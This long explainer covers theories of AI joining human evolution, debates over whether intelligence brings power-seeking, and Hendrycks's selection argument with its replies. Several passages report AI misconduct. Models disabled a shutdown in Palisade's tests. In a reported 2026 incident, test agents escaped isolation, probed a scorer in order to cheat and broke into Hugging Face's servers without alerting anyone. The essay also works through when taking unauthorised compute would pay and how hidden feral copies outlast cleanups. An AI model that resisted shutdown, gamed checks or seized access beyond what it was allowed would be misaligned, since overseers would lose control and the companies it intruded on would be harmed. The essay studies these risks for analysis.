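Rainey describes three ways AI might become involved in human evolution. Persistent AI only alters selection, but replicating AI and inherited AI could cause the combination of human and AI to reproduce.

**Persistent AI** systems last and improve through retraining but have no offspring. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. They can affect which people do well, and so which human traits spread, but only the humans reproduce. Rainey considers a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only if they are paired with a particular AI system. Selection would then act on the combination of person and AI, but the combinations would still not form a lineage.

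**Replicating AI** systems copy themselves with variation and form their own lineages. If certain humans and AI lineages became reliably coupled, the partnership could reproduce and evolve as a unit. But separate lineages can have conflicting interests. Szathmáry has warned of a hostile transition in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humans, as reported in TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*.

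**Inherited AI.** Each child receives an AI derived from the parents' own, as in Rainey's earlier proposal. The combination of human and AI then has parents and offspring, so selection can act on it directly. Rainey thinks this is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

I think the idea of inherited AI is logically sound, but the inheritance would spread much more slowly than AI changes. Suppose 1% of families pass on an AI that leads them to have 10% more children than other families. They would need about 48 generations, or more than 1,300 years, to become half the population (1.1⁴⁸ is about 97). AI companies replace their models within months. A child who inherited her grandmother's assistant would probably swap it for a better one, which would end the inheritance.

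Businesses could evolve faster. They already differ and compete, but they rarely produce new businesses that resemble them. Rainey suggests AI could change this if it held a company's routines, knowledge, training and ways of making decisions. The owners could copy the AI to a new site, hire people there, and get a second company much like the first. If each company took two years to produce a descendant, the new type, with the same 10% advantage, would grow from 1% of companies to half in about a century.

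Rainey expects companies like this to select, train and keep workers by how well they follow the AI's routines. A worker who didn't follow them would lose her job, but she could still have children. Such selection would therefore threaten workers' control over their own days much more than it would threaten the human lineage.

He also warns that the founders of a merger may not control it. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information would take control, regardless of which part made the other. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, however, people can change the rules about what children or companies inherit, because those rules are laws or habits. This advantage shrinks as people lose the ability to live without the system.

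### A looser test

Agüera y Arcas uses a looser test for a major transition, based on how large the change is on a planetary scale. The size of a change is a different measure from how closely partners have merged. The rise of oxygen transformed the planet, but it didn't merge cyanobacteria with anything. Aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera* that supply nutrients missing from plant sap. Mothers pass the bacteria to their offspring, and neither partner can live without the other. Aphids and *Buchnera* come close to being a single evolutionary individual, but the Earth would look much the same without them.

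AI could easily pass the planetary test without merging with humans. If machines covered a continent with power stations, the change would be enormous whether humans were part of the system, lived beside it or had died out. AI could therefore be the next major transition in this sense whatever happens to people. Rainey's test is more informative about their fate, although even a real merger could leave them anywhere from comfortable to miserable.

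### What present use of AI meets and lacks

Present human use of AI meets some of the conditions for a merger, but not the most important ones.

| Condition | Present situation |
|---|---|
| AI affects people's survival or number of children | Probably met, for example through dating apps and medical advice |
| Human–AI pairs differ from one another | Partly met: settings and histories differ, but millions of people share the same few models |
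| Each partner depends on the other | Mostly one-sided: AI systems need people, but people can still live without AI |
| Children inherit their parents' AI | Rarely met: some children get old phones or shared accounts, but no rule requires it |
| The pair reproduces as a unit | Not met |

Even where people depend on AI, the dependence is weaker than the biological kind. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, units that depend on one another fully have typically lost the ability to exist apart. A student who can't write an essay without a chatbot will struggle in an exam, but she can still survive without the chatbot.

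People might also merge with AI in how they think but not in how they reproduce. Shi (2026) makes this distinction in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg. Shi ranks human–AI relations on five levels, from ordinary tool use to a shared system of memory and thought. People commonly use AI to organise information today, and stable routines in which person and machine respond to each other are emerging. The highest level would require more than dependence on a tool, such as a driver's reliance on a navigation system. Among other things, a person's recollections would have to update the AI's records, and those records would have to reshape what the person later remembers and infers. Shi says that nobody has established that this happens.

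More capable models alone wouldn't fill the gaps in the table, because even a brilliant assistant doesn't change the bottom two rows if nobody inherits it. A law about children's devices could fill them, and so could a company that finds it can open a new branch by copying its AI manager and hiring people to follow the copy's instructions.

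## Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Rainey expects control of a merged system to go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate it, even if that part doesn't want control. Many people who fear AI instead imagine a machine that becomes intelligent enough to want power over them. Critics reply that wanting power is a habit of certain animals and has little to do with intelligence. Those who defend the fear answer that a machine could seek control without valuing it for its own sake, because control helps with almost every other goal. Both sides now have a real case to argue over, because in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's servers and left a long written record of their reasoning.

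### What dominance is

The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began recording which hens pecked which when he was ten, and published his account of the pecking order in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) uses a later definition. One animal dominates another if it has consistently won their repeated clashes and the other now gives way by default instead of fighting back. Dominance is therefore a relationship between two animals, and a hierarchy is the network of these relationships in a group.

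Giving way can be the weaker bird's best option. Suppose a piece of food is worth 1 unit to a bird, and losing a fight causes injuries that amount to a loss of 3 units. A bird that wins with probability p gains p − 3(1 − p) on average by fighting, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A bird that wins one fight in five would lose 2.2 units on average, so it should leave the food and look elsewhere. A rival that wins four in five would gain 0.2 on average. Once both birds know this, the stronger one eats and neither gets hurt. *Effects of supplementary feeding on interspecific dominance hierarchies in garden birds* gives the same explanation for why hierarchies reduce fighting.

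Natural selection can favour both yielding and the traits that win contests. Strauss and colleagues list several such traits, including large bodies in male elephant seals and testosterone in birds. Young spotted hyenas inherit their mothers' rank. Luck matters too, because an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win the next one. High rank isn't always worth having, since winning and keeping it can be hard on the animal.

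### Whether rank extends across species

Agüera y Arcas objects to treating whole species like rival monkeys. The objection holds for mates, since a jay and a sparrow never compete for a mate, but different species do compete for food, and some form dominance hierarchies over it.

Leighton, Drury and colleagues (2024) analyzed 88,988 encounters between birds, reported by volunteers at North American feeders, in *Unfamiliarity generates costly aggression in interspecific avian dominance hierarchies*. Two species were more likely to clash if they had similar diets, ways of feeding and body sizes. Blue jays and Woodhouse's scrub jays clashed with each other far more often than expected from their numbers, while dark-eyed juncos and mourning doves clashed far less often. Pairs of species that often used the same places fought less than expected, and one of the two won more consistently, as if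 both had learned which would win. Feeders put a lot of food in one spot, which may exaggerate the conflict, but dominance also affects where birds feed in forests. *Dominance and food availability alter avian space use at army ant swarms* reports that a dominant bird species changes where a weaker one feeds around the ants.

Dominance hierarchies can therefore include more than one species, but mainly where the species want the same thing in the same place. If people and machines ever formed such a hierarchy, the cause would more likely be competition over something like land or electricity than the machines' intelligence. The hierarchy would also require repeated contests, which are rare between birds of very different sizes.

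### The charge of projection

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He described intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and wrote that the goal has to come from somewhere else. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats his view that human despots are a product of hormone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate.

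In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. People tend to confuse the two because intelligence helped our ancestors gain status. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Both sexes are highly intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun also argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

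Paper wasps are not considered highly intelligent, yet Strauss and colleagues mention that the wasps' facial markings signal status. If wasps have hierarchies and female elephants can do without them, a drive to dominate does not come with intelligence.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *What Does AI Want?*, attributes much of the confusion to using the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are lasting drives, tied to a sense of self and an urge to stay alive. A program's goals are narrow, context-dependent targets, and a chatbot that receives no request does nothing. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but the genes for those markings spread because the trick works. A deployed language model's future does not depend in this way on whether it fools anyone, so Boudry calls its deception a mere appearance.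 He accepts that natural selection over very many generations of AI could produce real drives.

The weak point in this argument is that AI can also acquire drives by imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people scheming for power, so a model could reproduce that behaviour without sharing our evolutionary history. Boudry himself says that a system able to mimic deceptive people can be worrying enough. Such a system could defraud people even if it had no evolved interests of its own.

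### Why almost any goal could lead to power-seeking

The usual reply to Pinker doesn't mention rank at all. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing for the sake of something else, and the convergence is that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. The argument goes like this:

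1. A system has a goal that it has not yet achieved.
2. It can work out which actions would help.
3. It will probably fail if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal first.
4. More money, computing power, information and access would make most goals easier to reach.
5. It therefore has a reason to keep running and to gain resources.
6. People control the off switch and most of the resources, so it also has a reason to weaken their control.

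The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so even this errand gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Carlsmith (2021) concludes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have such incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. Commenters under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, some of them admirers of Pinker's books, complain that he keeps answering a claim about a lust for domination and never addresses the argument about incentives. The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, made the same distinction when he said that the real risk was competence, not malice.

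The argument shows that a system has a reason to acquire resources, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of finishing its task with the computers it has and a 90% chance with twice as many. If it takes the extra computers without permission, there is a 30% chance that someone notices and shuts it down before it finishes. Its chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so it does better to take them. If the chance of being noticed and shut down is 50%, its chance of success falls to 45%, and it does better to obey. A system that also gave weight to obeying its instructions might leave the computers alone in either case.

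The result changes if the task is impossible by permitted means. Obeying the rules then has no chance of success, so if success is all that counts, breaking them is better whenever doing so might work.

Steps 1 and 2 also limit the argument to systems that can consider a wide range of actions over a long enough period for extra resources to be useful. A chess program has a goal and plans well, but it considers only chess moves, so it never tries to acquire a second computer. Boudry denies that present systems have the kind of lasting goals the argument would require.

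### The gorilla comparison

Russell makes a further point with what he calls the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas descend from the same animals, which lived several million years ago. Humans later became much more capable, and the future of gorillas now depends largely on what people do with forests, mines and guns. Gorillas have declined in number and status because farmers wanted fields, miners wanted metals and hunters wanted meat, not because anyone decided that humanity should rule them. Gorillas have no way to change what people decide.

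Instrumental convergence is a claim about what a machine would try to do, whereas the gorilla comparison requires only that one party is far more capable and acts on a large scale. But people have a major advantage over AI that gorillas never had over humans. They design and test AI systems, own the power stations that supply them, and can refuse to build a system they don't expect to control. The gorilla comparison describes what could happen after people lose that advantage.

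Mountain gorillas are a more hopeful case. Their population has grown to just over a thousand because people chose to protect them, so the two species coexist, but only humans set the terms.

### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown. They did so less often when Palisade explicitly told them to allow it, but o3 still interfered in some runs.

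Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, because a model that shut down would leave its assigned problems unfinished. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Clarifying the instructions should not make a survival instinct disappear, so the result fits much better with a system trying to complete its assignment, as in step 3 of the instrumental argument. It also suggests that clear instructions can sometimes remove the problem.

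### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much larger case arose outside any planned study of motives. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of a model that could use a computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

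OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private records on its servers. Most were copies of an unreleased research model.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs it uses can't be exploited through the flaw specified in the instructions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they concluded that if they just submitted that answer, an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold clues.

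The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't read their records, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

### What the agents were after

Each agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers had an AI system label the reasons that appeared in the writing of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

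| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

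The main reason for about 60% of them was to learn about the scorer. None of the categories concerns power over people or rank among the agents. This supports Pinker's side of the argument, since the agents broke into a company but showed no wish to rule it.

The third and fourth rows support Omohundro and Bostrom. Two thirds of the agents showed interest in infrastructure or login details, which would be useful for many purposes. Cotra told Patel that the agents often acted for "instrumental convergence-type reasons", such as improving their internet access because it might help later. Earlier cheating by AI agents had usually been much more direct, like editing a test so the agent's program would pass.

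Training offers a partly different explanation. According to Cotra, OpenAI's own report says that training had taught agents to collaborate and that some training runs had rewarded attempts to break out of their restricted environments. An agent might then seek access out of habit, without calculating that it would be useful. But training can't have rewarded this particular plan, which took days and had many new parts. Cotra thinks the agents combined trained habits with a general ability to plan. It's hard to say how much each contributed, particularly because OpenAI didn't let the investigators run the main model again.

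### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents volunteered for experiments on the scorer that could end their runs or ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. This attitude to their own survival fits neither a film villain nor the simplest version of the instrumental argument. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then decided that its own prospects were close to nothing anyway and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, tried to postpone, and apparently went ahead after a third agent urged it to keep its promise.

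This is consistent with instrumental convergence if the goal belonged to the group. An agent that expects to fail has little reason to keep running for its own sake, but its last act may help hundreds of others. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which continued the work. Boudry cites the point that AI systems are often loose collections of short-lived models with no lasting, unified self. These agents fit that description, and they still sustained a long project.

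The newcomer then became the main coordinator, and while active it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents mostly followed its assignments, though it hadn't beaten them in any contest. Strauss and colleagues distinguish dominance from prestige, influence that comes from knowledge or skill. The coordinator's position looks more like prestige. Elsewhere on the board, one agent asked permission to email a stranger for access to some data and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulative.

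Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but such scruples rarely made much difference. At least one agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

### How far to trust the record

All of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote, and written reasoning may omit or misstate what caused an action. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack, to read some 1,300 transcripts. They say they didn't closely check the reasons in the table, and that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The absence of remarks about wanting power is therefore weaker evidence than the fact that the agents broke into servers.

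Readers of Boudry's essay cited the incident against him in the comments, and one called it functional self-preservation. The volunteers make that description doubtful. Boudry's account of narrow targets fits the incident better, because the agents were trying to pass a test that someone had given them. But he also calls such targets circumscribed, and this one put very few limits on what the agents were prepared to do to reach it.

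Cotra (2026) gives a more alarming assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also forecasts that within another six months agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents in July put little effort into hiding from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

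### Harm without hostility

Hugging Face happened to store data that might have described a scorer. It wasn't a rival of the agents and had done nothing to provoke them. For a few days it lost control of part of its own systems, a small and temporary displacement in position. The loss would have been the same if the agents had hated it. Gorillas likewise lose a forest whether the people who clear it dislike gorillas or have never thought about them.

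Motive still affects how an intrusion ends. The coordinating agent seems to have lost interest in the attack when its helpers found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs under test. An agent that wanted to control the company would have had reason to stay. But a system whose goal always benefits from more resources, such as earning as much money as possible, would have no natural stopping point.

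The stronger party's motive also determines what the weaker party can do. A hen that gives way to a stronger one usually avoids a beating, because the stronger hen wants submission. Yielding does not help a person whose land or electricity a machine needs for another purpose. That person would need a way to refuse or something to offer in exchange.

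## Would natural selection among AI systems work against humans?

Boudry doubts that today's AI systems want anything, but he accepts that natural selection could eventually produce machines that do. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection will act on AI whether or not anyone plans it, and that it will favour systems that spread at people's expense. His argument has six steps:

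1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates.
2. AI systems will form such a population.
3. Competition pushes companies and armies to adopt whatever systems work best and to supervise them less.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.
6. If those systems are also far more capable than people, humans could lose control of their future.

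Step 6 describes a loss of position, but Hendrycks thinks human extinction is possible too.

### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated the three conditions in step 1, and Hendrycks expects AI to meet them easily. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so there will be many kinds of AI. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones or reusing their training data, so traits carry over. And some systems gain far more users than others.

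A design can spread without anything resembling birth. When Microsoft gave up on its web browser Internet Explorer, it based the replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

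- z is the value of the trait in one system, and z̄ is its average over all of them.
- w is the number of successors that a system leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the two. It is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors.
- Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors, and E means the average over all systems.

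Suppose an honest AI system scores 0 for deceptiveness and leaves one successor, while a deceptive system scores 1 and leaves three. The covariance is 0.5 and the mean number of successors, w̄, is 2, so selection raises the average score by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose developers retrain the deceptive system's three successors until each scores 0.4. The retraining term is then −0.45, and the average falls to 0.3, even though the deceptive system left more successors.

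The equation applies to any trait, so it doesn't show which traits will spread. Hendrycks needs a further argument that selfish systems will leave more successors than others and that developers won't remove selfishness as fast as it spreads.

### Why selfish systems might spread

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour increases its own spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered. The mother then mates again sooner, which helps the male spread his genes even if he knows nothing about them. By the same definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand.

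This broad definition makes step 5 easier to establish and step 6 harder. A program that replaces a bookkeeper is selfish in this sense, but it doesn't threaten human control of anything beyond the accounts.

Some of Hendrycks's examples are more worrying. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second company's AI has more options, so it may earn more and attract imitators. Or a company might have two AI systems, one easy to switch off and one so involved in daily operations that switching it off would stop the business. The company will probably keep the second longer, even if neither system cares about surviving.

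War could also push people to give AI more autonomy. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they do this, and certain defeat if they don't but the enemy does. They may reasonably accept the 10% risk. If both sides accept it and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19% (1 − 0.9²).

He also argues that developers have been trading safety for performance for decades. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. Later systems learned their own methods, which worked better but were much harder to understand. This is good evidence that competition can lead developers to give up transparency, but not that the winning systems were selfish in any dangerous way.

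Selection can also favour cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that this cooperation would extend to humans. Animals often help relatives, who carry many of the same genes, but AI systems would resemble one another far more than they resemble people. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems would not benefit from including humans who contributed nothing. Very intelligent systems might also become more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them.

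### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several defences and admits that each has weaknesses:

- **Better objectives.** An AI could simulate a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories, so that no single theory decides everything. But training rewards only the behaviour that trainers can observe. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road.
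- **Internal checks.** A separate module could act as a conscience by blocking immoral actions, and inspectors could examine how a system reaches its decisions. Selection might then favour systems that sincerely misjudge how harmful their plans are.
- **A coalition.** Many AI systems could join together to restrain any one that seeks power. This fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, or if the coalition turns against people.
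- **Regulation and coordination.** Rules could reduce the competition that drives selection, but this would take unprecedented cooperation between countries and companies.

He recommends combining them, because a system that gets past one defence may not get past the next.

### The missing model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without building a formal model, though biology and economics have plenty of suitable ones. Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that few people look for a ruthless assistant. People can also use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's pay to its results when the employer can't observe its effort.

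The contracts seem less promising than the customers. A contract works only if the AI wants something that people can give or withhold, and rewarding an agent for results encourages it to fake them. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get good marks.

A simple model shows how much customers could matter. Suppose an AI that cuts corners earns its users slightly more, so companies make 5% more copies of it than of an obedient one. In each generation, people catch and withdraw a fraction c of the corner-cutters. For each copy an obedient system leaves, a corner-cutter leaves 1.05 × (1 − c), so the corner-cutters' share grows only if c is below about 4.8%. If people catch 2%, the ratio of corner-cutters to obedient systems roughly quadruples in 50 generations. If they catch 10%, the ratio falls to about a seventeenth of its starting value.

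In Cowen's account, customers raise c by rejecting assistants that behave badly, while in Hendrycks's, deceptive systems lower it by hiding what they do. The direction of selection therefore depends on facts about detection that neither Cowen nor Hendrycks provides. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model of human and AI populations, but it concerns how the two depend on each other.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

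*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, appeared in *Philosophical Studies* as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that spaniels do too. Spaniels vary, resemble their parents and have different numbers of puppies, yet their evolution has made them friendly.

Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian. He rates each population on several dimensions, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Wild animals are strongly Darwinian on most dimensions. Empires are a marginal case, because they compete and grow but don't clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without variation.

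| Dimension | Strongly Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Traits come from one or two parents | Developers borrow from many systems, including rivals' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Random errors and recombination | Largely deliberate design |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

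Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most. They accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by "natural selection" partway through his argument. His early steps use the term in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion relies on what selection does when nobody is choosing. In an appendix, Hendrycks says that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. The difference doesn't matter for Lewontin's conditions, but breeding and wild selection often favour opposite traits. Aggression may help a wolf, while a dog that attacks people may not live long enough to breed.

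### Domestication

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are at best half domesticated. By this test, AI was thoroughly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People decided which models to train, release and withdraw, so GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through natural selection.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Those systems would be doing what someone had chosen them for, so people who want to prevent the harm would need to stop whoever was selecting them.

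A clever enough system might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because a system has a motive to hide its selfishness only if it is already selfish. But a system could acquire such a motive without selection, by imitating people or because power helps with its task. They set such cases aside as non-Darwinian, though they grant that the distinction would be little comfort after a catastrophe. Their reply therefore addresses only one of the ways AI could become dangerous.

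They also deny that competition between companies must make products more dangerous. Flying has become much safer while airlines compete for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

These examples involve failures that are easy to see. After an air crash, everyone knows which airline was responsible. A person whose AI adviser has been flattering her into bad decisions may never find out, and may recommend it to her friends. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it has so many uses, while engineers understand the main ways reactors fail.

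### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Szathmáry, the virus researcher Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. The abstract, as given in The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In breeder scenarios, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without that control.

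Programmers have bred software since the 1960s using genetic algorithms, which make many variants of a solution, test them, and build the next generation from the best. In an ecosystem such as Ray's Tierra, programs compete without anyone scoring them, although Tierra's programs never left their simulated computer.

Müller's group thinks some recent methods are moving towards the ecosystem end. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses their main example, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Some new versions are also better at writing further versions. Boudry objects that this is breeding, because human-designed programming tests still largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right about who designs the tests, but designing a test, as people did with ExploitGym,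 doesn't give someone full control over how others pass it.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller's group objects to the domestication comparison mainly because farmers and AI developers select for different traits. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at opening gates, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, the very advantage that lets people control their livestock. Each successful generation of AI therefore narrows the cognitive gap that keeps developers in control.

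Boudry answers that developers have spent decades selecting for better chess computers, which now far outplay every human and are no harder to control. But a general agent that can write software and use the internet has many more ways to get around a restriction than a chess program does. His better point is that greater ability doesn't by itself give a system a reason to escape. Selection for intelligence may not make a system more likely to resist control, but it would make one that did resist harder to stop.

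Müller's group also warns that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria kill people without any intelligence. *Robot Evolution* makes a similar point about physical machines, which could do significant harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants do.

### What happens if AI goes feral

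An animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. Similarly, an AI would go feral if it copied itself onto other computers without supervision. If the copies varied, natural selection could then act on them. Müller's group, Boudry, Friederich and Hendrycks agree that this would be dangerous, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Feral AI systems might be very hard to eliminate, because a clean-up that misses some copies favors the ones best able to evade it. Suppose a feral program has a million copies, and 100 of them have a mutation that hides them from detection software. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the visible copies, leaving about 1,000 of them and all 100 hidden ones. If both types multiply equally until there are a million copies again, about 91,000 will be hidden. A second clean-up leaves roughly 900 visible copies and all 91,000 hidden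 ones, so 99% of the survivors have the mutation.

Boudry accepts this mechanism but expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been adapting to each other for decades without either side winning permanently. Obedient AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. He admits that humans are an important exception, having helped exterminate many large animals, but points out that those animals had no equivalent of friendly AI to defend them.

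The comparison with parasites depends on whether feral AI would need humans as a parasite needs its host. A program that runs on people's computers would stop if people no longer kept the power stations running. But the brown tree snakes on Guam could wipe out birds without starving because they also ate lizards. Programs that could run their own power stations could similarly survive without humans.

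Boudry and Friederich also suggest that very intelligent machines might choose their own successors, so selection would no longer be blind. This weakens the case for expecting them to evolve aggression. But machines that design their descendants for their own purposes have escaped human control as completely as machines that evolve blindly.

### How close is it?

In a PNAS commentary published in July 2026, Boudry said that Müller's group had "overstated" how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Reply to Boudry*, published with the commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite reports that current AI systems can already copy themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They say that this ability did not arise through evolution, but that it makes a move to an ecosystem possible.

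Evolution requires more than the ability to self-copy. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter requirement for computers to become humanity's successors: they must replicate entirely without human help and continually get better at it. A copied program that can't pay for electricity or find new computers is unlikely to start a lasting lineage. But even Boudry thinks it plausible that AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone deliberately releases it. He and Müller's group disagree much more about when this will happen and how bad it will be than about whether it could happen.

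In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", comparing the escape of AI to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Boudry replied that the virus's lineage had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues say he misunderstood them. They meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly before the pandemic.

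The underlying dispute is over how much evidence should be required before acting. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. Boudry answers that excessive caution can also kill people, citing countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots even though Covid caused far more of them. But he concedes that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would be far less burdensome than a ban on AI, and both sides already support it.

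### What is being selected?

The word "AI" can refer to a trained model, one running copy of it, or a product that combines several models. Selection that favors one of these may not benefit the others. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures". Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and an architecture is its overall design. Whole systems don't face the pressure to survive that animals do.

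If Drexler is right, we have no reason to expect a running copy of an AI system to evolve a fear of being switched off. A person's skin cells die by the million without reducing how many children she has, so selection hasn't shaped them to live indefinitely. The behavior of the agents that sacrificed their own runs for the group in July is consistent with this.

However, Boudry's claim that a deployed model has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone goes too far. Developers keep popular models in service and build new ones from the methods that worked. Hendrycks describes AI companions whose users may become so attached that they resist switching them off, even if the companions turn out to be dangerous. A model that pleases people with comforting lies could therefore spread even if it has no wish to.

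Müller's group would also agree with Drexler that parts can evolve separately. The group recommends treating add-ons and merged models as genetic material. A useful add-on could spread a harmful behavior through thousands of products, even if no product had a survival instinct.

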